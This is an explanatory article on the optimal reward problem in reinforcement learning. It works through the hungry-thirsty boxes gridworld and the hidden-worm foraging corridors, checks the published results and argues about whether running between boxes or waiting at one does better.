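# Searching for reward functions in hungry-thirsty and foraging gridworlds

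## Fitness, reward and the search for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, experimenters normally use one signal, the reward, both to train the program and to measure how well it has done. The optimal reward problem separates these two uses. An experimenter fixes a measure of success, called fitness, and then looks for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness when a given program learns from it. In the first experiments, the best reward function did not resemble fitness.

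Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) posed the problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* because they wanted to explain why evolution gave animals the rewards they have. Software designers also have to choose rewards. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a designer who wants a chess program to win. Wins come only at the end of a game, so it may help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen, even though the designer does not care about queens.

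### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent and an environment that interact in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in a state, such as the agent's position on a grid and whether it is hungry. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly at random), and the agent receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. If the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, the environment is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and the agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much future reward as possible.

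Most agents give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Singh and his coauthors set γ to 0.99 for their learning agents, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

Rewards are often rare and late, which makes it hard to tell which earlier actions deserve the credit. The usual remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a state or an action. In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After every step it revises one entry:

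$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s_{t+1},b)\right]$$

The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward that sum. Suppose α is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, the old entry is 0, the step brought no reward, and the best entry in the next state is 0.5. The new entry is then 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.05. Repeated updates spread the value of a meal backward along the route that leads to it.

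The agent also has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry in its table. In their experiments, Singh and his coauthors initialized the table with random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001, so every untried action starts with an estimated value near zero.

Q-learning converges to an optimal policy given unlimited time and a suitably shrinking learning rate, but these simulated agents had a fixed learning rate and lifetimes of 10,000 to 75,000 steps. They could not later recover whatever they failed to collect while still learning.

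### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which work without learning, from secondary rewards, which gain their power through experience. Food is a primary reward, and a sound that has often come just before food becomes a secondary one. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, matches primary reward to a learning program's reward function, which is in place at birth and stays the same for life. He matches secondary reward to the value function, because a state that regularly leads to food gains a high value, and reaching it then reinforces the actions that came before.

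On this picture, primary reward for food alone would often be enough given enough time, because learning would attach value to everything useful for getting food. Whether learning does so fast enough within one lifetime has to be tested by experiment.

In Barto's account, the agent in these models is only the learning component of an animal or robot. Hunger and thirst belong to an "internal environment" outside that component, as does the critic, which computes reward. A reward function can therefore depend on the state of the body as easily as on a box or a patch of ground.

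### The definition

Singh, Lewis and Barto defined an optimal reward function in words. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a formula:

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A history h is the full record of one agent's observations and actions over its lifetime, and F(h) is its fitness, a single number such as the amount of food eaten. The expression ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ denotes agent A living in environment E and learning from reward function r_A. Because the environment and the agent's exploration involve chance, the same pairing can produce many histories, and the inner expectation averages fitness over them. The outer expectation then averages over environments drawn from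 a set 𝓔 with probabilities P, for example grids with food in different places. The arg max selects r*_A, the reward function with the highest average fitness in the candidate set 𝓡_A.

The subscript A covers the learning algorithm, the way the agent represents states, and every other setting, so a reward function that is optimal for one agent may be a poor choice for another with a better memory or a longer life. The discount factor is also part of the agent. Fitness is not discounted, so a meal at step 9,000 adds as much to F(h) as a meal at step 9.

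Otherwise, fitness can be any function of the history. The 2009 version assumed Markov decision processes and rewards that depend on the agent's state, while the later one also allows environments that the agent can only partly observe and rewards that depend on its past. Sorg drops the distribution, reasoning that a set of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random draw. He also uses engineering terms instead of evolutionary ones, calling fitness the designer's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe the usual practice of giving an agent its designer's goal as a confound, and argue that agents with limited computation often do better with a different goal.

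Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) use the same formulation in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, defining the best reward function as the member of a set that maximizes the trained agent's fitness. In their system, though, language models write the reward functions as computer code and also devise the fitness measure from a written description of the task.

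Singh and his coauthors expected the two kinds of adaptation in the formula to pick up different facts. If food lies in a different corner of each grid, a reward for standing in the northeast corner is useless on average, so the agent has to learn the food's location in each life. But a reward function can encode, from the agent's birth, a fact that holds in every grid, such as that thirst prevents eating.

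### How the search worked

In the 2009 experiments, which used Q-learning agents, the search ran as follows.

1. Take a reward function from the candidate set, and choose a learning rate α and an exploration rate ε.
2. Draw an environment at random.
3. Give the agent a fresh Q table and run it for one lifetime, learning from the chosen reward function.
4. Compute the fitness of the resulting history.
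5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.
6. Do the same for other pairs of α and ε, and keep the highest average as the score of this reward function.
7. Move on to the next reward function, and at the end keep the one with the highest score.

The sixth step makes the comparison fairer. A reward function with large values may need a different learning rate from one with small values, and a single shared setting could have favored one of them by accident. With this step, the search selected combinations of reward function, α and ε, although the formula treats the agent as fixed. Sorg and colleagues distinguish the best reward for an agent whose other settings are fixed from the joint optimum over rewards and settings, and in their experiments they approximate the former.

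Singh and colleagues exhaustively searched a grid of values between −1 and 1, scoring 3,240 reward functions in an environment with food and water, where a thirsty agent could not eat, and 54,000 in one where food was inside boxes. This takes a lot of computation. The published averages for the boxes experiment cover 200 sampled environments, and 54,000 candidates with 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each come to 108 billion steps for one pair of α and ε. The search also relied on human judgment, because the researchers chose the grid's values for the boxes experiment after trying out various reward functions there.

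The "evolutionary" perspective is an interpretation of the search, in which fitness stands in for reproductive success and the search stands in for natural selection. The search program had no population, inheritance or mutation, so it was not a genetic algorithm. The definition does not specify a search method, and other researchers have since used genetic programming and gradient ascent.

An earlier simulation did have births and deaths. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992, often dated 1991), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents moved about a two-dimensional world with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two neural networks. An evaluation network, inherited and fixed for life, rated how good the current situation was. An action network chose the next move, and only its starting weights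 were inherited. The change in rating from one step to the next was the reinforcement signal that adjusted the action network. Agents with enough stored energy reproduced, with mutations, and no outside score decided which ones survived.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before dying out. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. In early generations, the genes that made agents rate nearness to food as good stayed nearly constant, while the genes for initial behavior varied. Later the pattern reversed, apparently because agents now inherited the habit of approaching food and no longer needed to learn it.

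Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this work is close to their aims, but say it differs in lacking a general theoretical framework and in evolving secondary reward. Its inherited network rates situations, so it acts as a value function. In the 2009 design, the agent inherits only the reward function and has to learn the values itself.

### The baselines

Singh and his coauthors used two classes of reward function to measure how well fitness alone works as a reward, which helps show whether a winning reward function benefits from other features. A simple fitness-based reward gives a positive amount for events that raise fitness, such as eating, and zero for everything else. A fitness-based reward in the wider sense gives c for those events and d for everything else, where d can be any value below c, including a negative one.

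All of these agree with fitness about which lifetimes are better. Suppose a lifetime has T steps and n of them raise fitness by one each. The undiscounted total of reward is then

$$cn + d(T-n) = dT + (c-d)\,n$$

Since T is fixed and c exceeds d, more meals always mean more reward, but the choice of d can change how quickly a Q-learning agent learns. With d = −0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps failing to find food gradually learns that its familiar actions are worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99), or −1. Actions it has not tried still have values near zero, so the agent tries them. With d = 0, the values of familiar and untried actions all stay near zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the untried ones. This effect is known as optimistic initialization, and Singh and his coauthors suggest it is probably why simple fitness-based rewards did so badly.

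The wider class is therefore the more informative baseline. A reward function that beats only the simple kind may do so just because its negative values drive exploration. If it also beats the best available pair of c and d, it must depend on a distinction that fitness leaves out, such as whether a hungry agent is also thirsty.

### What the definition guarantees

An optimal reward function can never have lower expected fitness than a fitness-based one, because the candidate set includes the fitness-based rewards and the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member. Sorg states the one condition, that the designer's own reward is in the set. The result allows a tie and does not establish how large any advantage will be.

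The guarantee is also limited to average fitness, for one agent, over one distribution of environments. The optimal reward may do worse than a fitness-based reward in some of the sampled environments if it does enough better in the others, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Most importantly, it applies only to the reward function that truly maximizes average fitness, which nobody in these experiments claimed to have found. Singh and colleagues describe their aim as finding a good reward function, since finding the optimal one is usually intractable. A grid search can miss the optimum because it skips the values between its points, and because each score is a noisy average over a finite number of lifetimes.

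Noise matters because picking the top score favors candidates that were lucky. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, explains the effect for settings such as learning rates, and it carries over directly to reward functions. If Ḡ is the measured average for a candidate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar{G}_h\right] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{G}_h\right]$$

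The best measured score is on average at least as high as the best true score, and usually higher. If all 3,240 candidates were equally good and their measurement errors were independent and normally distributed, the top candidate's measured score would exceed its true score by about three and a half standard errors. With 54,000 candidates, the gap would be a little over four. The fitness-based classes are much smaller, so their best members' scores are inflated less, which biases the comparison toward the unrestricted winner.

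This bias is probably not a large problem for the 2009 results. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the same bias for a deep-learning version of Q-learning. The bias was worst when researchers tuned separately for each environment on ten or fewer random runs, and it approached zero as the number of runs grew. Averages over 200 environments, with one reward function chosen for all of them together, are much safer. Singh and colleagues report that their comparisons between types of reward were significant at p < 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that threshold by 3,240, a crude correction for having picked the best of many candidates, gives about 0.03, before any allowance for the tuning of α and ε. For 54,000 candidates the same calculation gives 0.54, so the threshold alone is weak evidence for the boxes, and the argument there has to rest on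 the size of the gap.

The cleaner remedy is to test the winner again on fresh random runs and report only the second result. The 2009 paper describes no such retest, but Sorg and colleagues did one in their first experiment. They chose reward functions on runs of 10,000 steps, then evaluated the chosen ones for 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. A retest gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen reward function, but it can't show whether a better one scored badly in the first round by chance.

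## A reward for opening boxes before they hold food

One of the two 2009 experiments put the food inside boxes. An agent could eat only from a box it had just opened, but opening a box did not itself raise fitness. Singh and colleagues designed the experiment to see whether the search would select a reward for playing with and handling objects. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life.

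### The boxes world

The world is a grid of 6 × 6 squares. Walls divide it into four 3 × 3 rooms, and gaps in the walls connect the rooms. Two of the grid's four corners hold a box each. All six possible pairs of corners are equally likely, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat.

When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step. It then opens fully and the food, which Singh and colleagues describe as prey, escapes, so the agent must eat in the step right after opening. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, or after 10 steps on average, and a newly closed box holds food again. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. An agent in front of a closed box that chooses randomly among its six actions has a 1 in 36 chance of opening the box and then eating.

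The agent observes its position, its hunger, whether there is food in its square, and the status of both boxes, which it can see from anywhere on the grid. The reward functions in the search could use only hunger and the status of the boxes, so none could reward the agent for standing in a particular corner. Each of the 54,000 candidate reward functions assigned a value to each of the seven possible combinations of these features.

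Singh and colleagues ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and every closed box held food. In the step condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so nothing an agent did in the first 10,000 steps could raise its fitness directly. They meant the step condition as an extreme form of a developmental period, in which the agent can play before its actions have consequences.

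### The winning values

The search selected these rewards:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
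| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both winning reward functions assign the highest reward to eating, and a higher reward to the half-open states than to any other hungry state. A later review, *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), summarizes the result as a reward for "opening boxes". That is literally true in the constant condition, where the agent gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. In the step condition, the agent still gets a penalty for opening a box, but it is 0.01 instead of 0.05.

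The smaller penalty works as a reward because the agent only compares alternatives. Adding 0.05 to every value in the step column would make opening worth 0.04 and the other hungry states worth 0, without changing the optimal policy. The original negative values also encourage a Q-learning agent to explore, as negative fitness-based rewards do.

An agent that never opens a box receives −0.05 at every step, so its estimated values fall toward −0.05/(1 − 0.99), or −5. An agent that opens a box about every 12 steps receives a penalty 0.04 smaller each time, which raises the long-run value to about −4.7. Q-learning spreads this difference backward along the route to the boxes. During the half of its life without food, the agent therefore learns where the boxes are in its grid, how to reach them, and to open them. When food appears, the agent still has to discover that eating now works, but it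 is already at half-open boxes many times in every hundred steps.

The best fitness-based reward gives no such guidance. In the first half of the step condition, it is −0.01 in every state the agent can reach, so all the values drift toward −1 and the agent comes to value a half-open box no more than an empty corner. The agent's early optimism about untried actions also fades during these 10,000 steps, before there is any food.

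Shaping rewards are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Singh and colleagues cite Wiewiora's proof that adding them is equivalent to starting the Q table at different values. Learning eventually erases the effect of these starting values, so a shaping reward for handling boxes would help in the step condition only if its effect lasted until the food arrived. The winning reward function keeps rewarding the agent for opening boxes throughout its life.

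### Fitness over a lifetime

In both conditions, the best reward function produced more fitness over the lifetime than the best fitness-based one, and far more than the best simple fitness-based one. In the step condition, every agent's fitness was zero until step 10,000. Singh and colleagues found that the average fitness of agents with the best reward function then rose at a nearly constant rate, so they were eating at close to their full rate almost immediately. With the best fitness-based reward function, fitness rose slowly at first and then faster, because these agents were only then learning that opening boxes leads to food.

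The shape of these curves is good evidence that practice explains the advantage. If the winning reward had merely led to a better final routine, its agents would also have needed time after step 10,000 to learn it. The size of the advantage is known less precisely, because the published results are averaged curves without a table of totals.

A stronger reward for opening boxes did not always help. Agents trained with some of the other candidate rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the winning reward, but they ate less because they did not take the time to eat after opening a box. The winning reward avoids this problem by giving more for eating than for opening a box.

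### Running between the boxes or waiting at one

Singh and colleagues also report that the winning reward made agents run back and forth between the boxes, eating from each. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close, and ate from it again. The evidence for the running is indirect, based on the number of steps on which both boxes were open, but it is fairly convincing because only the agent can open a box. If the agent stays at one box, the other soon closes and remains closed, so the count hardly rises.

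The 2009 paper states without qualification that running between boxes leads to higher fitness than staying at one, but the 2010 paper limits the claim to most environments. In a footnote, Singh and colleagues explain that they chose the closing probability to make running better. An open box stays open for 10 steps on average, and the average trip between boxes takes fewer.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion while testing a faster way to search for rewards. They call the two policies "camping" and "foraging", and compare them by asking how likely the current box is to close before the agent could reach the other one. For a distance of d steps and a closing probability p of 0.1, their formula is

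$$P(\text{closes first}\mid d)=\sum_{t=1}^{d}(1-p)^{t-1}p = 1-0.9^{d}$$

They give four possible distances: 5 steps with probability 1/3, 7 with 1/6, 10 with 1/3 and 15 with 1/6. They report an average probability of 0.684 over these distances and conclude that waiting is optimal because this is above one half. Barto also co-wrote the papers that favor running, and Barto, Singh and Lewis repeat the 2010 claim and its footnote in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*.

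The reported figure does not follow from the formula, which gives 0.41, 0.52, 0.65 and 0.79 at the four distances. Their weighted average is 0.57, still above one half, so this error alone would not change the conclusion. The larger problem is that the probability of the current box closing before the agent could reach the other one does not measure how much the agent eats. About half of all waits end within seven steps, but a few last 30 or more and raise the average to 10. When the other box is seven steps away, the current box is slightly more likely than not to close first, yet the walk is three steps shorter than the average wait.

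The relevant comparison is the average number of steps per meal, assuming that every move succeeds and the agent makes no exploratory moves. A waiting agent spends one step opening the box, one step eating and an average of 10 steps waiting for the box to close, for an average total of 12 steps per meal at any distance.

A running agent spends d steps walking and two steps opening and eating. Sometimes it arrives to find the box still open and has to wait an average of 10 more steps. If it did not have to wait at the other box, 2d + 2 steps have passed since it last ate here, so the box is still open with probability a = 0.9^(2d+2). A wait at one box also gives the other more time to close, which lowers the long-run probability of having to wait to q:

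$$q=\frac{a}{1+\tfrac{10}{19}\,a},\qquad \text{steps per meal}=d+2+10q$$

At a distance of 5, a is 0.28 and q is 0.25, so a meal takes 5 + 2 + 2.5, or about 9.5 steps. The same calculation for every distance gives:

| Distance between boxes | Environments (of 6) | Chance that the current box closes first | Steps per meal, waiting | Steps per meal, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.41 | 12 | 9.5 |
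| 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.65 | 12 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.79 | 12 | 17.3 |

Running is better in three of the six environments, and waiting is better in the other three. Dabney and Barto's conclusion is therefore wrong for half of them, and "most" is too strong for an agent that always runs. The average distance is 8.7 steps, so the footnote's premise is correct, but an average below 10 doesn't imply that running is better in most environments.

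If every move succeeded, an agent that always runs would eat about 3.5 percent more over all six environments than one that always waits. But moves could fail in the experiment, and if one in ten did, the running agent would eat about 2 percent less than the waiting one.

An agent learns separately in each environment, so its policy can differ between them. It can also combine waiting with moving between boxes, since it sees both boxes from anywhere. When the boxes are 10 steps apart and the other box is closed at the end of a meal, the agent sets off for that box, but turns back if the one it just left closes within the first four steps. If both boxes are open, it waits where it is. This policy takes about 10.8 steps per meal, compared with 12 for waiting. With this option, moving between boxes beats pure waiting in five of the six environments, so the 2010 claim about most environments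 is right. In the sixth, where the boxes are 15 steps apart, waiting remains better.

In the constant condition, the winning reward function favors always running over waiting, even though always running brings about 7 percent fewer meals when the boxes are 10 steps apart. The function gives 0.7 for a meal when both boxes are open, but only 0.3 when the other box is closed, as it nearly always is for a waiting agent. In one 12-step cycle, the waiting agent collects 0.3 for the meal, 0.1 for the half-open box, −0.02 while both boxes are closed, and −0.05 on each of nine further steps beside the open box, for a total of −0.07. At the same distance, an agent that always runs collects about +0.15 per meal over 12.9 steps. No fitness-based reward could favor running here if the agent added up its rewards without discounting.

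The choice between the policies can explain only a modest part of the differences in fitness. An agent that used the better of the two plain policies in every environment would eat about 11 percent more than one that always waited. A perfect waiting agent would eat about 833 meals in 10,000 steps, while the fitness scale in Singh and colleagues' charts ends at 600, so even their best agents lost many meals to learning, exploration and failed moves. Dabney and Barto reasonably call the boxes world an easier task than the food-and-water world, because an agent that finds one box and never leaves it does nearly as well as one that always runs. That agent still has to learn to open the box and eat immediately, and in the step condition, with the winning reward, it can practice opening the box for 10,000 steps before there is anything to eat.

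## A reward for exploration: foraging for hidden food

In the boxes world, the food stays in the same places for an agent's whole life, so the agent can learn where it is. In another experiment, published in 2010, the food moves each time the agent eats and cannot be seen from a distance, so the agent has to keep searching throughout its life. Singh and colleagues also replaced the Q-learning agent with one that builds a model of its world and uses it to plan, to show that their framework works with more than one learning algorithm. The best reward function they found gives the agent reward mainly for doing things it has not done recently.

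### The corridors

The world is a grid of 3 × 3 squares. Walls between the rows form three corridors that are closed on the right and joined by the left-hand column. There is always one worm, at the right-hand end of one corridor. The agent can move in four directions or eat. Moves always succeed unless a wall blocks them. As in the boxes world, each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. A new worm immediately appears at one of the other two ends, chosen at random. Neighboring ends are five moves apart, and the top and bottom ends are six.

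At each step, the agent observes its position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm in its square. These observations are not a full state, because they leave out past events that help predict the future. An uneaten worm stays where it is, so an agent that remembered finding the bottom corridor empty could rule out that corridor. But when the agent returns to the shared column, its observation is the same as if it had never checked the corridor. A full state would also include which ends the agent has visited since its last meal.

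The environments in this experiment all use the same fixed map and differ only in the random sequence of places where worms appear, so a result averaged over 200 environments is an average over 200 such sequences.

### How the agent gets stuck

The agent learns by counting. If it has taken action a in state s a total of n(s, a) times, and n(s, a, s′) of those led to state s′, it estimates the probability of that transition as

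$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

It assumes that an action it has never tried in a state will leave that state unchanged. After every step, it updates these estimates and works out the value of every action by applying this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing:

$$Q_d(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{d-1}(s',a')$$

The discount factor γ is again 0.99. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. Its planning is essentially complete for its model, but the model is wrong because it treats each observation as a full state.

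Every fitness-based reward leads this agent to rank its actions the same way, so the negative values that made the Q-learning agents explore make no difference to it. Singh and colleagues therefore used only one fitness-based reward, which is 1 in satiated states and 0 in all others.

With this reward, an agent that has never eaten values all its actions equally, so it wanders at random until it eats a worm. Suppose it had entered that corridor end only once before the meal, and found the worm there. Its model now predicts that moving into this square leads to a worm with probability 1. The worm is now in another corridor, but the agent steps back, returns, and finds nothing. The estimate falls to 1/2 after this first failure, 1/3 after the second, and 1/(m + 1) after m failures.

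This number never reaches zero, but the estimate for each of the other two ends is exactly zero, because the agent has either found no worm there or never been there. The planner therefore keeps choosing the one place where the worm cannot be, and the agent goes back and forth between the last two squares of the corridor. Singh and colleagues say the model "hallucinates" food where the agent found it before.

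A shaping reward could not help, because this agent already follows the policy that is optimal in its mistaken model, and shaping would leave that policy optimal.

### A reward for neglected actions

The search considered reward functions with two parts:

$$r(s,a)=\beta_F\,\phi_F(s)+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

The feature φ_F is 1 if the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise. The second part is the inverse-recency reward, in which c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s, according to its history h. This feature is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2, 0.9 when c is 10, and 0.99 when c is 100. The weights β_F and β_c determine how much the reward depends on eating and on choosing actions not taken recently in the current state.

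Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change what the agent does, so only their ratio and signs matter. The search sampled pairs of weights on a circle of radius 1, more densely where needed. It separately tested setting both weights to zero, which makes every action tie, so the agent behaves randomly. The best pair had a weight of 0.147 for being satiated and 0.989 for inverse recency.

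*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) used a similar bonus, proportional to the square root of the time since the system last tried an action. In one test of three systems, a shortcut opened in a maze after 3,000 steps, and only the system with the bonus found it. Before the shortcut opened, the bonus had slightly lowered that system's rate of reward, because the system kept rechecking a maze that had not changed. In the worm world, the food moves after every meal, so rechecking always has a purpose. Sutton's bonus grows without limit, while the one in the worm experiment never exceeds its weight of 0.989.

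### One tour of the corridors

A tour from the top end to the middle end, then to the bottom end and back to the top, takes 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 moves and uses every passage once in each direction. If an agent repeats this tour without finding a worm, it last made each move 16 steps ago, so each move earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/16), or 0.927.

The tour passes three times through the left-hand square of the middle corridor, where the agent has to choose between all three corridors. The table shows the recency reward for each choice, with the number of steps since the agent last made that move from that square in brackets:

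| Move of the tour | Agent has just come from | North, to the top corridor | East, into the middle corridor | South, to the bottom corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Top | 0.824 (6) | **0.927 (16)** | 0.907 (12) |
| 8th | Middle | 0.890 (10) | 0.742 (4) | **0.927 (16)** |
| 14th | Bottom | **0.927 (16)** | 0.890 (10) | 0.824 (6) |

Each time, the agent gets the highest reward for entering the corridor it has gone longest without searching. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting behavior to a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying the next. The counts serve as a rough memory of where the agent has been, information that its observations don't include.

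The table covers only the immediate reward for moves between squares, but the agent also plans ahead. The counts stay fixed during planning, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain for closely related agents in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. If pushing against a certain wall would earn 0.98 now, the agent plans as if it would earn 0.98 every time. It may therefore plan to push forever, but after one push the recency reward for that action drops to zero and the agent makes a new plan.

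### Why a small weight on eating is enough

An agent standing on a worm must prefer eating it to walking away. Each new worm appears at a different end, so since it last ate at this one, the agent must have walked to another end, eaten there and walked back, which takes at least 12 steps. The recency reward for eating is therefore at least 0.989 × (1 − 1/12), or 0.907, while leaving can earn at most 0.989. Eating also makes the agent satiated on the next step, which adds 0.99 × 0.147, or about 0.146, more than the difference of 0.082. The agent may push against the walls a few times first, but this only delays eating by those steps, since the worm stays where it is.

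The reward function must still give some weight to eating. Singh and colleagues point out that without this weight, the agent would eat a worm only as a by-product of trying neglected actions.

A large weight would bring back the original problem. On the regular tour, an agent finds a worm on two of every three visits to a corridor end, so its model predicts a worm with probability 2/3 each time it enters one. Right after a meal, the true probability at that end is zero. Suppose the agent has eaten and taken one step back from the end. Under its model, the expected reward from returning for another meal is 2/3 × 0.147 × 0.99², or about 0.096. But the agent last made that move three steps ago, so the recency reward for it is only 0.659, compared with at least 0.927 for walking on. This loss of at least 0.268 outweighs the expected reward from the meal, so the agent leaves the corridor.

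If the weights were equal, the falsely predicted food reward would be about 2.4 times the loss in recency reward, and the agent would turn back. This rough calculation ignores later steps, but it agrees with Sorg's explanation for the large weight on recency, which is that the weight has to offset the model's false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage exploration.

### Results

Singh and colleagues averaged fitness over 200 environments and lifetimes of 10,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues tested the same weights for 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials, and added a much more capable agent for comparison:

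| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps | Steps per worm in the longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behavior | 60.5 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Fitness-based reward | 1.09 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Belief-state agent | not tested | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The results for the fitness-based reward are what one would expect if nearly every agent ate one worm and then got stuck. Agents averaged 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, and their rate in the longer test works out to only about 1.7 worms in 200,000 steps.

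The belief-state agent plans using a record of which ends it has visited since its last meal. Its result is nearly the best possible in this world. From the top or bottom end, an agent should check the middle first, which takes 6 steps including the meal if the worm is there and 11 if it is not. From the middle, checking the other two ends in either order takes 6 or 12 steps. Each end supplies a third of the meals, so the average is (8.5 + 8.5 + 9)/3, or 8.67 steps per worm. This equals 0.1154 worms per step, and the agent's measured rate was 0.1153.

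The best reward function therefore reached about 65 percent of the optimum in the longer test. Most of the shortfall has causes other than the lack of exact memory, because an agent that repeated the 16-move tour and ate whatever it found would need 9 steps per worm and reach 96 percent of the optimum.

The more likely cause is that the inverse-recency reward also encourages useless actions. When the agent is hungry and there is no worm in its square, it has five possible actions in each of nine squares, or 45 combinations. Only 16 of them move the agent. The other 29 are pushes against walls and attempts to eat when there is no worm. All of them become attractive again once the agent has gone long enough without trying them. Sorg later measured recency by location instead, so that the agent got more reward for visiting a square it had not been to recently, and reports that this worked better.

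### The two papers' figures for the best reward

Both papers give the same weights for the best reward, but agents using it ate 408.7 worms in 10,000 steps, or 0.041 per step, compared with 0.0745 per step in the longer test. Neither paper explains the difference. The random agents ate at the same rate in both papers, which suggests that the worlds were the same, and the fitness-based agents got stuck in both.

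The difference in lifetime is the most obvious possible explanation. If agents with the best reward started slowly, this would matter much more over 10,000 steps than over 200,000. An agent that ate nothing for its first 4,600 steps and then ate at a steady rate of 0.076 worms per step would match both figures. Sorg says these experiments concerned only long-run performance, and a 200,000-step test suits that aim.

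The variation between lifetimes also suggests an uneven start. Singh and colleagues report that the best agents ate 408.70 ± 13.685 worms and call the second number a standard deviation. This label is probably wrong, because they also report 1.086 ± 0.037 for the fitness-based agents. Each agent eats a whole number of worms, so a mean of 1.086 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.28. The ± figures are more likely to be the uncertainty of the mean over 200 lifetimes. If so, the standard deviation of the best agents' totals was roughly 100 to 190 worms, depending on whether the ± figure is one standard error or about two. Some of these agents must then have done far worse than others in their first 10,000 steps.

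The assumption about untried actions could cause such a start. After its first meal, the agent has not tried any action while satiated, so its model predicts that any action will leave it satiated forever. This mistake adds as much as 0.147/(1 − 0.99), or 14.7, to the value of another meal at the same end, about 100 times what a meal adds once the agent knows that satiation ends after one step. To correct the mistake everywhere, the agent has to try five actions at each of three ends, which takes at least 15 meals. Until then, it may return too often to places where it has already eaten. This explanation follows from the agent's design, but neither paper reports a test of it, and the two implementations may also have differed in unreported ways.

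### How much the reward improved fitness

Singh and colleagues describe the gain over the fitness-based reward as several orders of magnitude. Agents with the best reward ate 376 times as many worms in 10,000 steps as agents with the fitness-based reward, but this ratio depends mostly on how long the agents lived. The fitness-based agents got stuck and ate almost nothing more as time passed, while the others kept eating, so the ratio was about 8,700 in the longer test.

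Random behavior is a better baseline, and the best reward beat it by a factor of 6.8 in the shorter test and 12.4 in the longer one. Unlike the Q-learning agents, the planning agent had no exploration rate for the search to tune, so with the fitness-based reward it could not escape its false prediction. If it could have taken random actions at a tunable rate, a rate of 100 percent would have produced about 60 worms per lifetime. The gain over a fitness-based agent tuned this way could therefore have been at most about 6.8-fold in the shorter test. That would still be a large improvement, but it could be smaller if some intermediate rate worked better.

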